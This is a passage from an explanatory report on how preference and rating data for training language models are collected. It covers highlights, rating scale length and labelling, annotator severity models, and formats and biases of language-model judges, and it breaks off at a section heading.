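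Wang and colleagues warn that a dataset of a different size, on different subjects or with more structured guidance for annotators could give a different result. All three versions also scored below the helpfulness regression, which reached 93.0%. Writing an explanation can take hundreds of tokens, while the regression needs the equivalent of one. They recommend using such a model to help a person who makes the final decision, since that person can read the explanation and judge whether it makes sense.

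### Highlights in the text

A score describes the whole response, while a highlight shows which part the annotator objected to. If she marks B's sentence about salt, a developer can penalize that sentence and leave the correct boiling time alone. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues used highlighted errors in long answers to train separate reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. They gave rewards during the response instead of only at the end, and reported better answers than with a reward model trained on preferences.

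CH-Wang and colleagues used highlights to create new training pairs. Four annotators compared pairs of responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to difficult questions about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. They marked passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better response. Across 277 responses, they marked 1,303 passages they disliked and 145 they liked. The marked passages averaged about 80 words, so many highlights covered whole paragraphs.

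When all four annotators judged the same 100 items, they agreed moderately on which response was better, with a kappa of 0.47, but hardly at all on which passages they highlighted and what reasons they gave. The paper argues that these differences aren't real disagreement, because annotators didn't have to mark every fault and might have accepted each other's marks. The researchers could have tested this by showing annotators one another's highlights and asking whether they agreed.

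The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice, even though it added about ten highlights and forty ticked reasons. Either marking the text replaced much of the thinking that a plain choice requires, or the two tasks differed in some other way. The questions and responses were long, so highlights would add proportionally more time to a short answer.

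The Llama model then rewrote each response to fix one disliked passage at a time. Each step gave a training pair, with the revised version as the winner. In 263 human comparisons, the assistants trained on these pairs did better than one trained on annotators' choices:

| Training pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4-based judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 | 1355 |
| Annotators' choices between two responses | 1465 | 1376 |
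| Original and first edit | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| Every step of the rewrite | 1634 | 1629 |

With a lead of 169 points, the best assistant should win about 73% of comparisons with the one trained on choices. The size of the lead is uncertain, because its 95% interval with human judges runs from 4 to 247 points, but the difference was also large with the automatic judge. Using every step was not significantly better than using the full rewrite.

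The experiment doesn't show how much the highlights contributed, because it doesn't test having the Llama model revise its responses without human feedback. Such revisions might also have made good training pairs. Nobody checked whether each edit was an improvement, and CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a half-finished rewrite can be worse than the original because its style or goals become inconsistent.

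### Comments, sketches and corrections

Annotators with the right skills can fix a response themselves. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other kinds of feedback on web pages written by a language model. Twenty-one professional designers spent 10.5 minutes on each of four tasks: choosing the better of two pages, writing comments on a page, drawing boxes on a page with a note for each, and editing a page in design software. A language model used the comments and drawings to improve the pages, which gave pairs of an original and a better version.

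Six researchers then looked at a sample of the pairs without knowing which version was supposed to be better. The times below are the total time spent on each task divided by the number of items:

| Feedback | Items collected | Seconds per item | Researchers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two pages | 1,063 | 12 | 49.2% |
| Written comments | 152 | 87 | 57.3% |
| Drawings with notes | 181 | 73 | 63.6% |
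| Direct edits | 64 | 207 | 76.1% |

Drawings took less time than comments because designers could point to a button instead of describing where it was. When drawing, designers wrote notes that were half as long, but they made more per page.

Designers chose between pages that had already passed an automatic quality filter, so the two were often similar. Direct edits paired a flawed page with a professional's improvement of it, which is a much easier comparison. The agreement figures therefore don't show that designers judge badly when they choose. Edits still have a practical advantage because they create pairs with a clear difference. Also, two opposite choices cancel out, but two designers can fix the same flaw in different ways without contradicting each other.

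When Wu and colleagues trained page-writing models on each kind of feedback, drawings gave the best results and direct edits came second. Comments and choices brought no improvement or made the model slightly worse, even though there were almost six times as many choices as drawings. They suggest that drawings beat edits because there were nearly three times as many drawings. The six judges were members of the research team, though they didn't know which model had made each page, and each pair of models was compared only about 27 times.

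Text is easier to edit than a web page. An annotator could delete B's false claim about salt in a few seconds, and the two versions of B would then differ only in that sentence. A reward model trained on this pair would be less likely to learn a general preference for short answers than one trained on a choice between A and B. But the pair doesn't show whether the corrected B is better than A, so a developer who collects edits still needs comparisons between different responses.

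## How many points should a rating scale have, and how should they be labelled?

Annotation projects score responses on scales of two to a hundred points, and many call these Likert scales. Rensis Likert, the American psychologist who introduced the method in 1932, gave people a series of statements about one topic, asked how strongly they agreed with each, and added up the answers. The Likert scale is the whole set of statements, and each statement is a Likert *item*. In work on language models, however, "Likert scale" usually refers to a single score. For example, *Beyond correlation* (2024) uses the term for rating each of 100 items from 1 to 5.

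The difference matters because errors partly cancel when item scores are summed. If single items correlate with each other at 0.5, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.83 for a five-item sum. A single helpfulness score from one annotator isn't summed with anything, so reliability figures for true Likert scales overstate its reliability. Averaging scores from several annotators also partly cancels errors.

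### When averages mislead

A scale is *ordinal* if only the order of its points is meaningful, and *interval* if the steps between them are also equal. Averaging the ratings treats these steps as equal. Suppose an annotator rates two responses from each of two models as "very poor", "poor", "fair", "good" or "excellent". Model X gets "good" twice, and Model Y gets one "excellent" and one "poor".

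| Numbers for the five points | Average for X | Average for Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | X |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 4.0 | 5.0 | Y |

Both sets of numbers keep the points in order. The second set fits an annotator who thinks an excellent response is far better than a good one, but her ratings don't show which set is right.

Renumbering the scale can't always reverse a result. If one model's share of responses rated at or above each point is at least as large as the other's, its average will be at least as high under any increasing set of numbers. Here X has the larger share rated "good" or better, while Y has the larger share rated "excellent", so the winner depends on the numbers chosen. Developers can check whether the result depends on the numbering before they report an average.

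Few researchers seem to worry about whether the steps on a rating scale are equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, cite a survey of 38 papers with Likert ratings, of which 31 treated the steps as equal and only one gave a reason. They also prove that averaging ratings can lead to the wrong choice of model even when annotators see the steps as equal, because whole-number scores don't record differences within each step.

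For example, suppose an annotator perceives quality on a continuous range from 0 to 5 and rounds up to the next whole number. Model X always writes responses of quality 3.0, which score 3. Half of Model Y's responses have a quality of 3.1 and score 4, and the other half have a quality of 2.1 and score 3. Y gets a higher average score than X (3.5 against 3.0) even though its average quality is lower (2.6 against 3.0). This reversal can only happen when the models' true averages are less than one point apart. It also requires an unlucky distribution, such as Y's quality falling just above whole numbers. When quality varies widely, rounding up adds about half a point to both models' average scores.

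Ethayarajh and Jurafsky then tested the usual method, averaging scores on a five-point scale, on stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. They expected five results, such as each larger model beating the next smaller one, but the average scores produced only two. All five appeared when annotators instead read samples from two sources and estimated how often they would prefer one to the other. The second method changes what people judge as well as the scale, so the experiment doesn't show that unequal steps or rounding caused the three misses.

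A regression reward model makes the same assumption as an average, because its squared error counts a one-point miss equally anywhere on the scale.

### Two points, seven or a hundred?

Adding points to a scale reduces rounding error but not the annotator's own inconsistency, so most of the gain comes by the seventh point. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100 and an annotator's judgments of the same response vary with a standard deviation of 15. With a three-point scale that divides the range into equal bands, rounding error raises the total standard deviation to about 17.8. The total is 16.1 with five points, 15.6 with seven, and almost exactly 15 with a hundred.

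Psychologists have found a similar pattern. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000), 149 people, mostly students, rated five aspects of the service at a store or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated all five aspects on eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 points and one with 101, in random order. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings.

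In the table, retest reliability is the correlation between the two rounds, and validity is the correlation with an overall rating from the same questionnaire. The last two columns show the respondents' ratings, from 0 to 100, of each scale.

| Points | Retest reliability | Validity | Quick to use | Lets me express my feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 86.6 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
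| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 85.5 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 85.1 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83.5 | 69.0 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 82.9 | 76.0 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 70.6 | 79.3 |

Preston and Colman also measured how clearly each scale separated the third of respondents who gave the highest overall ratings from the third who gave the lowest. The three-point scale did worst, with a *t* statistic of 16.8, compared with 20.8 for both the five-point and seven-point scales and 23.4 for the 101-point scale.

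They recommend 7, 9 or 10 points and say that the popularity of five-point scales is less justified. The case is fairly strong against two to four points but weak against five, because five-point scales didn't differ significantly from any longer scale in reliability, validity or discrimination. The preference for longer scales comes mainly from respondents, who felt that they could express themselves better.

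Reviews of survey research also leave the best number of points unsettled. Krosnick and his co-authors concluded in 1997 and again in 2010 that five to seven points work best. DeCastellarnau (2017), in *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, drew on 88 publications and found support for 5–7 points, for 7–10 and for 11, as well as several studies in which the number made no difference. Most evidence favoured more than two points.

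These results need some care when applied to judging model responses. In Preston and Colman's study, reliability describes how consistently a scale distinguishes between respondents, so someone who rates everything highly in both rounds makes the scale look more reliable. In annotation, such generosity is an error because the scores should distinguish between the responses being rated. An equivalent study would have annotators score the same responses on scales of different lengths and measure how well each scale distinguished between those responses.

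Annotators also use the same scale hundreds of times, with guidelines that define its points, so a long scale might become easier with practice. How quickly they can pick a rating matters less too, because they spend most of their time reading.

Evidence from language tasks suggests that noise in individual ratings is a bigger problem than too few scale points. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), annotators scored summaries from 1 to 7 and agreed poorly about coherence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22. Averages over many judgments were still stable, with a split-half reliability of 0.96. Adding an eighth or ninth point would hardly help annotators who disagree this much.

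Scores can also pile up at the top of the scale. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), users gave 44% of about 3,600 chatbot conversations the highest score, 5 out of 5. An expert rescored 50 of these conversations and gave 27 of them 4 or lower. A stricter definition of the top score might separate the very good conversations from the good ones, but adding points lower on the scale wouldn't.

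### Wording the points

A 2006 summarization competition labelled the points on its 1 to 5 scale "very poor", "poor", "barely acceptable", "good" and "very good". The middle label is closer in meaning to "poor" than to "good", so the labels aren't evenly spaced, even though the numbers are. Better wording can encourage annotators to see the steps as equal but can't guarantee that they will.

Most studies in DeCastellarnau's review found that scales with a label on every point were more reliable than those with labels only at the ends, although two older studies found the opposite. Full labels took more effort to read and made people more inclined to agree with statements, but less inclined to choose the extremes. Labels with a fixed meaning, such as "not at all" and "completely", helped people use the scale in the same way. One of the reviewed works found short labels more reliable than whole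 sentences, which suggests using short labels on the screen and keeping long definitions in the guidelines.

The numbers on a scale should also match its labels. People read a label more negatively when it is paired with a negative number, so a scale from −3 to 3 is better for comparisons with two opposite sides than for scoring a single response.

Whether to include a midpoint depends on what the scale measures. On a *bipolar* scale, which runs between opposites such as "A is much better" and "B is much better", the midpoint is a neutral answer and raises the same problems as a tie button. A *unipolar* scale runs from none of a quality to a lot of it. The midpoint of a correctness scale, for example, means "moderately correct", so there is less reason to worry that annotators will use it to avoid deciding. DeCastellarnau found that most evidence suggests that midpoints affect the quality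 of survey answers, but this evidence concerns bipolar scales.

Survey research gives clearer advice on question wording. A project can ask annotators how strongly they agree that "this response is clear", or ask directly how clear the response is. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, found that direct questions produced higher-quality answers. According to the Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice of Response Scales*, this was true in most of the countries studied, and agree-disagree questions did not improve with more than five points.

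One reason is *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Another is that disagreement can be ambiguous, since an annotator who disagrees that a response "is the right length" might think it too long or too short. Neither problem depends on whether people are judging their own attitudes or someone else's text, so this result should carry over to annotation better than the results on the number of points do.

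### Do sliders record finer judgments?

*Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP* (Belz and Kow, 2011) compared a scale of seven labelled points with a slider that recorded positions from 0 to 100. For each scale, eight students rated descriptions of images and 22 university staff rated weather forecasts. People wrote some of the texts, and several computer systems generated the others. The table shows agreement between raters, measured by Kendall's W, and the number of pairs of text sources whose ratings had a statistically significant difference on each scale.

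| Texts and quality | Agreement, seven points | Agreement, slider | Pairs separated, seven points | Pairs separated, slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, adequacy | 0.60 | 0.47 | 8 of 28 | 7 of 28 |
| Images, fluency | 0.64 | 0.68 | 14 of 28 | 15 of 28 |
| Forecasts, clarity | 0.50 | 0.49 | 24 of 55 | 25 of 55 |
| Forecasts, readability | 0.53 | 0.48 | 23 of 55 | 26 of 55 |

The text sources' average scores on the seven-point scale and the slider correlated at about 0.95. Belz and Kow could also check the validity of the ratings for the image descriptions, because other people had tried to identify the right image from each description. These people's success correlated with the adequacy ratings at 0.91 for the seven-point scale, and at 0.87 and 0.93 in two rounds with the slider.

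Belz and Kow recommend sliders because they did at least as well as discrete scales and raters strongly preferred them. But the two scales seem to have performed about equally well. Different people used each one, and when the same eight students repeated the slider task, their agreement on adequacy rose from 0.47 to 0.60, a change as large as the biggest difference between the scales.

People tend to round numerical answers to multiples of five, so a slider with a hundred positions yields only about twenty distinct judgments. The marker's starting position can also affect the result. DeCastellarnau cites one study in which starting it in the middle, as Belz and Kow did, or on the right led to more missing answers and more bias than starting it on the left.

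A scale with many points lets annotators place a new item between two they have already scored. Roitero and colleagues cited this advantage in a 2018 study of search results, which compared a 100-level relevance scale with two-level, four-level and unbounded scales. Their crowdworkers also used the 100-level scale efficiently from the first task. Judging relevance is closer to judging responses than rating a restaurant is, but relevance is only one of the things that could make a response good.

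PRISM, a 2024 dataset of conversations between language models and about 1,500 people from 75 countries, uses a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and stores the result as a number from 1 to 100. These numbers are easy to average, but two people with the same opinion of a response may give it different scores, such as 70 and 90.

### Strict and lenient annotators

Suppose two annotators score responses from 1 to 7. Both score P, Q and R, but only the first scores S and only the second scores T:

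| Response | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 3 |
| Q | 3 | 5 |
| R | 4 | 7 |
| S | 4 | – |
| T | – | 5 |

T has a raw score of 5 and S has a 4, but S should rank above T because Annotator 1 thinks S is as good as R, Annotator 2 thinks T is only as good as Q, and both think R is better than Q. Annotator 1 is stricter and uses less of the scale.

Standardizing the scores, as Kreutzer and colleagues did for translations, fixes this. Annotator 1's average is 3.25 and her standard deviation is 0.83, so S becomes (4 − 3.25)/0.83, or 0.90. Annotator 2's average is 5 and her standard deviation is 1.41, so T becomes 0.

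The same correction fails when annotators see responses of different quality. Suppose two equally strict annotators each score three responses. The first scores an old model's responses 2, 3 and 4, and the second scores a better model's responses 5, 6 and 7. Standardizing each annotator's scores turns both sets into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The difference between the models disappears, and the old model's best response, a 4, now ranks above the better model's worst, a 5.

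Nobody can tell from these six scores alone whether an annotator is strict or the responses are weak. Randomly assigning many responses to each annotator solves this, because the sets will then have similar average quality. PRISM's participants chose their own topics, so their average scores can differ for reasons other than strictness.

Standardizing also leaves the steps within each annotator's scale uneven. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky add that giving everyone the same scale isn't enough to make averages across people meaningful. Drawing on a 2003 proof by Boutilier, they show that the averages are meaningful if all annotators also agree on the best and worst possible outputs and give them the same scores. A translation project can come close to this by showing annotators a correct and an incorrect reference translation, but a request to write a story has no single best response to show.

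### Estimating strictness and quality together

Standardizing looks at each annotator separately. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which educational testers have used since the late 1980s for essays and oral exams, estimates the quality of every response and the severity of every annotator at the same time:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{score } k+1)}{P(\text{score } k)} = \theta_i - \rho_j - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of response $i$, $\rho_j$ is the severity of annotator $j$, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of the step from score $k$ to $k+1$. Suppose a response has quality 1 and the step from 5 to 6 has difficulty 0.5. Given that the score is either 5 or 6, an annotator with severity −1 has an 82% chance of giving a 6, and an annotator with severity 1 has a 38% chance.

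The model estimates each step from the data, so the steps need not be equal. The estimates can also show that a scale has too many points. If the step from 3 to 4 is harder than the step from 4 to 5, then 4 is not the most likely score at any level of quality, and annotators might do just as well without it.

The model is closely related to Bradley-Terry. On a scale with only two points, suppose an annotator gives the higher score to exactly one of responses A and B. The odds that it was A are

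$$\frac{e^{\theta_A - \rho_j}}{e^{\theta_B - \rho_j}} = e^{\theta_A - \theta_B}$$

Her severity cancels, which leaves the Bradley-Terry formula.

The many-facet model can estimate severity only if annotators score some of the same responses. This overlap can be indirect, as when Annotators 1 and 3 each share responses with Annotator 2. But if two groups of annotators share no responses, the model can't separate a stricter group from one that had worse responses, unless the project assigned responses at random. Having everyone score a small set of the same responses is enough to connect the groups.

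The *graded response model* is more flexible. It gives the chance that annotator $j$ awards at least a score of $k$:

$$P(\text{score} \geq k) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_{jk})\big)$$

$a_j$ measures how sharply she distinguishes good responses from bad ones, and $b_{jk}$ is the quality at which she is as likely to score below $k$ as to score $k$ or higher. Because each annotator has separate values of $b$, this version can correct for someone who avoids 1 and 7. On a 7-point scale, it needs seven numbers per annotator, while the basic many-facet model needs one. It therefore suits projects in which each person scores many responses.

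Both models assume that an annotator's habits stay the same. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that an annotator's severity can depend on whose work she is judging and can change over a session. She might be strict with code and lenient with poems, or become more lenient as she tires.

After fitting a Rasch model, researchers can convert each estimate of quality back to the original rating scale. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) does this for essays by language learners. The result is a "fair average", the essay's expected score from a rater of average severity. A developer could train a regression reward model on fair averages instead of raw scores.

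Several papers from 2026 apply these models to AI evaluation. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses the many-facet model on ratings of hate speech, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it separately to human and machine ratings of summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish propose using item response models to correct human labels for differences between raters. These papers all deal with scores. Nobody seems to have used such a model to correct preference labels and then tested whether the reward model improved.

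An annotator's severity cancels out when they simply choose between two responses, but not when they grade how strongly they prefer one. An ordinal loss could account for this by learning separate thresholds for each annotator, but the dataset would have to record who gave each label, and some pairs would need labels from several people.

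## Which formats work when a language model gives the ratings?

Many preference datasets now take their labels from a *language model judge*, which scores or compares responses in place of a person. Model judges are attractive mainly because they are cheap. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues collected 24,600 scores from GPT-3.5 for $150 and 46,500 comparisons for $600, or about 0.6 cents per score and 1.3 cents per comparison. At these prices, a developer can ask every question twice. With many models, the developer can also see how likely the judge was to give each possible answer. But model judges have weaknesses that people don't, and some formats expose those weaknesses more than others.

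### Three ways to ask

For a single score, the developer shows the judge the egg question with response A and asks for a number from 1 to 7. For a pairwise choice, the developer shows both responses and asks which is better, then asks again with B first. If the judge picks A both times, A wins. If it picks whichever response comes first, its answers conflict, and developers usually record a tie. Bansal and colleagues used this rule with GPT-3.5, and *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses it with GPT-5.1.

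The third option is a *probability-weighted score*. Before a language model writes a number, it assigns a probability $p(k)$ to each number $k$ that it could write. Instead of taking the likeliest number, the developer averages them all:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{k} k \, p(k)$$

Suppose the judge gives these probabilities for the two egg answers:

| Response | Score of 5 | Score of 6 | Score of 7 | Likeliest score | Weighted score |
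|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 6 | 6.2 |
| B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 6 | 5.8 |

The whole-number scores tie, but the weighted scores put A ahead.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared whole-number scores with weighted scores on RewardBench, using a 9-point scale. GPT-4o's whole-number scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the weighted scores picked the right response in 72% of those. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 35% and 69%. With a tie counted as half right, weighting raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama. Breaking ties explains nearly all of the gain, since getting 72% of the tied pairs right instead of 50% adds 3.7 points for GPT-4o. Using a 99-point scale did not reduce ties for GPT-4o, whose whole-number scores then tied on 20% of pairs.

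Weighting helped less when the judge wrote an explanation before giving a score, because the explanation put nearly all the probability on one number. Llama's weighted accuracy was only 72.7% with explanations. These are 2024 models, and newer ones that reason at length before answering may leave even less spread to average.

### Are comparisons easier to mislead?

Comparing responses makes their differences stand out, including ones that shouldn't matter. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with *distractors*, rewrites that change a response's style but not its content. One rewrite made the response more assertive, another denser and more academic, and a third extremely polite and accommodating. The judges were two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They made every comparison in both orders and gave probability-weighted scores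 from 1 to 7.

The researchers first recorded which of two responses to an MT-Bench question each judge preferred. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing response to include a distractor, under instructions to do so without changing facts, figures or even mistakes. The rewrite reversed about 35% of preferences when the judges compared responses, and 9% when they scored them. The rates were nearly the same for all three distractors, and larger judges did no better than smaller ones.

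Some of those reversals may have been reasonable. A rewrite by a stronger model can make a weak answer clearer as well as more assertive, and a neutral rewrite would have shown how much the added clarity mattered. A second experiment avoids this problem because the correct choice is known. For prompts with three formatting rules, such as using exactly three paragraphs, GPT-4 wrote a response that followed the rules and versions that broke one, two or three of them. Comparisons and scores both generally favored the response that followed the rules. When the researchers made the rule-breaking versions more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially when only one or two rules were broken, while scores hardly changed.

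Two responses that followed every rule and differed only in style should have tied. They did in 85–93% of cases with scores but only 2–7% with comparisons, even though judges making comparisons could answer "tie". Weighted scores should almost never be exactly equal, so Tripathi and colleagues presumably rounded them before counting ties. If so, the distractors may have affected scores less partly because the scores were too coarse to reflect small differences of any kind.

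### When comparisons do better

That coarseness is a drawback when one response is better than the other. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses to Arena prompts. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 59.8% of pairs tied. When it compared the responses directly, 3.9% tied. Among the pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels had a winner, direct comparison picked that winner 78.5% of the time.

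*PersEvalBench* (2026) found something similar with five judges and 403 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response made appropriate use of what the assistant knew about the user and the other didn't. The table compares these results with those of Wang, Zhang and Choi, who used weighted scores. Ties in the table count as half right.

| Judge | What counts as right | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
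|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | reference scores stored with the data | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Five judges in PersEvalBench | the response built to be appropriate | 81.0% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o | unanimous human choices on MT-Bench | 83.6% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | unanimous human choices on MT-Bench | 81.5% | 80.0% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | unanimous human choices on MT-Bench | 81.6% | 75.4% |

The stronger judges did better with comparisons, and the small ones did better with scores. But only the last three rows measure agreement with people, because Landesberg doesn't describe the reference scores as human votes.

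In PersEvalBench, the right response scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and the two responses tied in 35.9%, so the wrong one scored higher in only about 1%. When the model compared the two responses instead, it was wrong 11% of the time. Scoring therefore suits a developer who would rather discard a tied pair than train on a wrong label. The frequent ties also help to explain why Tripathi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their equal-quality test, the responses differed only in style, so a tie was the right answer.

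Comparisons also lose some of their advantage when there are more responses. Landesberg reports that when GPT-4.1-mini chose the best of four responses on a fixed token budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring them. The result was the same in a small trial with GPT-5.

Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, found a case where scores matched experts better than direct comparisons did. They tested 12 open models, mostly from 2024, on replies to hateful posts. Preferences derived from Qwen 2.5 72B's coherence scores agreed with the experts' preferences at a kappa of 0.35, compared with 0.25 for its direct comparisons. But the experts had only scored the replies, so the researchers derived their preferences from scores too. Half of the pairs came out tied, which favours a judge that also produces many ties.

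Newer judges have become much better at recognizing correct answers but only slightly better at predicting what people prefer. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 models compare responses from MT-Bench, which has human labels, and JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, agreement with the labels (kappa) rose from 0.31 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, but only from 0.45 to 0.49 on MT-Bench.

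Ties probably account for part of the low MT-Bench figures. The best judge there, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched people on 84.9% of the pairs that people hadn't called ties. With two equally common labels, that agreement rate would give a kappa of 0.70, but its kappa was 0.51. That figure seems to include the tied pairs, and a judge that nearly always picks a winner gets most of those wrong.

Norman and colleagues also report almost no correlation between response length and any judge's verdicts, at most about 0.01. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce correlations of around 0.02, so 21 values this small are hard to trust, and they are weak evidence that current judges no longer favour wordy responses.

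### Why ask in both orders?

Some recent judges still favour a response because of its position. In the MT-Bench test by Norman and colleagues, the first response's win rate differed from 50% by 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 points for the small Qwen 3 8B. Qwen gave almost the same verdicts each time it judged the same pairs, so repeating a question with the responses in the same order wouldn't have revealed the bias.

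A win rate near 50% can also hide reversals, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. In *mimeo* (2026), a test of AI agents given skills drawn from experts' public writing, Claude Opus 5 judged pairs in both orders and gave the same verdict for 54% to 88% of them, depending on the question and experiment. A GPT-5.6 model did so for 54% to 79%. Both judges could call ties, so the reversals include changes between a win and a tie.

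Developers can't simply correct for a preference for the first response, because a model may favour the second instead. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), but in *BayesJudge* (2026) it favoured the second in 83% of the summary comparisons where order mattered. The content of the responses can also trigger the bias. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges always called a tie between two identical plain texts, but order effects appeared when one response displayed citations and the other didn't. A check with identical texts can therefore miss the bias.

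*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which tested smaller models including GPT-5.4 mini, found that order effects occur mostly when the two texts are close in quality. It is therefore often reasonable to record a tie when the model's answer changes after the texts are swapped, but this can leave many comparisons without a preference. In *WARP* (2026), the rule turned 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's comparisons into ties.

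Averaging the probabilities from both orders keeps more information than the strict rule. Suppose a judge gives response A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when A comes second. The strict rule records a tie, while the average is 65% for A, which a developer can use directly as a soft label. But asking in both orders corrects only for position. The judges in the distractor tests were asked in both orders and still changed their preferences about a third of the time.

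### 0 to 5, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared three scales in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items from six benchmarks, and fractional scores were allowed. The researchers averaged each group's scores and measured agreement between the averages by *intraclass correlation*, which is 1 when the scores are identical and falls if one group tends to give higher scores.

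| Scale | All six benchmarks | MT-Bench | SummEval (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.517 | 0.582 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.570 | 0.463 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.470 | 0.567 |

The paper recommends a 0–5 scale, but it did only slightly better than 0–100. Rerunning Gemini 2.5 Flash with different amounts of randomness moved its agreement with the students on the 0–100 scale between 0.70 and 0.78, with no clear trend. The 0–10 scale did worst overall but best on MT-Bench, the benchmark closest to ordinary chat, although each benchmark contributed only 25 items.

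The poor result on the 0–10 scale may also be partly due to the students. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while agreement among the six women stayed at 0.93. The type of task mattered more than the scale, since agreement was above 0.83 on every scale for the benchmarks on toxicity, sentence similarity and moral choices.

Li and colleagues changed only the scale's range, so their results don't show whether labelling each point or writing a more detailed rubric would help. For some purposes, named categories may be more useful than a score on any range. PersEvalBench also asked judges whether a response used the user's history too little, too much or appropriately. Neither a score nor a choice between two responses shows which of these mistakes the judge found.

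### UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues released in 2023, was one of the first large preference datasets to rely on a language model judge. For each of about 64,000 prompts, GPT-4 scored four responses from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also critiqued each response and gave it an overall score out of 10.

Later that year, the data company Argilla noticed that some responses with a perfect overall score had harsh critiques, and estimated that about 2,000 might be affected. Because each response also had four aspect scores, Argilla could rebuild the preference pairs from their average instead of the faulty overall scores.

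GPT-4 scored all four responses together on each aspect, so a response's score could depend on the other three. Tripathi and colleagues tested for this dependence by having two Llama 3 models rank UltraFeedback responses in threes. Swapping one response for another reversed the order of the remaining two in 7–17% of cases. When the models chose between pairs instead, their preferences were circular in 7.6% of cases for the larger model and 10.8% for the smaller one. GPT-4's scores may have been more stable than Llama 3's judgments.

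### What carries over from human annotators?

Several problems from survey research also affect model judges. *Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) borrowed three standard survey checks for careless answers: relabeling the options, reordering them, and asking the question in reverse ("What is *not* the main contribution?"). When Llama 3.1 models classified 816 biomedical papers, these checks changed 5–25% of their labels, with fewer changes for larger models. The models are now old, but the checks are easy to run on any judge. GPT-5 used only 20 values on a 100-point scale, which resembles people's habit of rounding to multiples of five.

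A language model judge's labels don't get worse during a long session if each pair comes in a new prompt, because earlier pairs aren't in its context. Its severity shouldn't drift either, unless the provider changes the model. Tired human annotators may overuse a tie button, but this is less of a concern with model judges because those in the distractor tests called too few ties.

Combining several raters may help less with models than with people, because models can make the same mistakes. In the tests by Alali and colleagues, two models from different developers agreed with each other on coherence with a kappa of 0.76, but neither model's kappa with the experts was above 0.21. A majority vote among such judges would look reliable because they agree, but it would mostly repeat their shared errors.

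## How does the screen layout change the judgments?

Most annotators compare two responses side by side, with the conversation above them and the answer buttons below. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into steps. The annotator has to understand the conversation, read both responses, find the parts that correspond, decide which version of each part is better, and combine these decisions into one choice. In the egg example, the boiling time is in A's only line and somewhere in B's three paragraphs, so she has to look back and forth to check that the two match. She also has to notice that B makes a claim about salt that A doesn't.

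### Side by side, stacked or in turn

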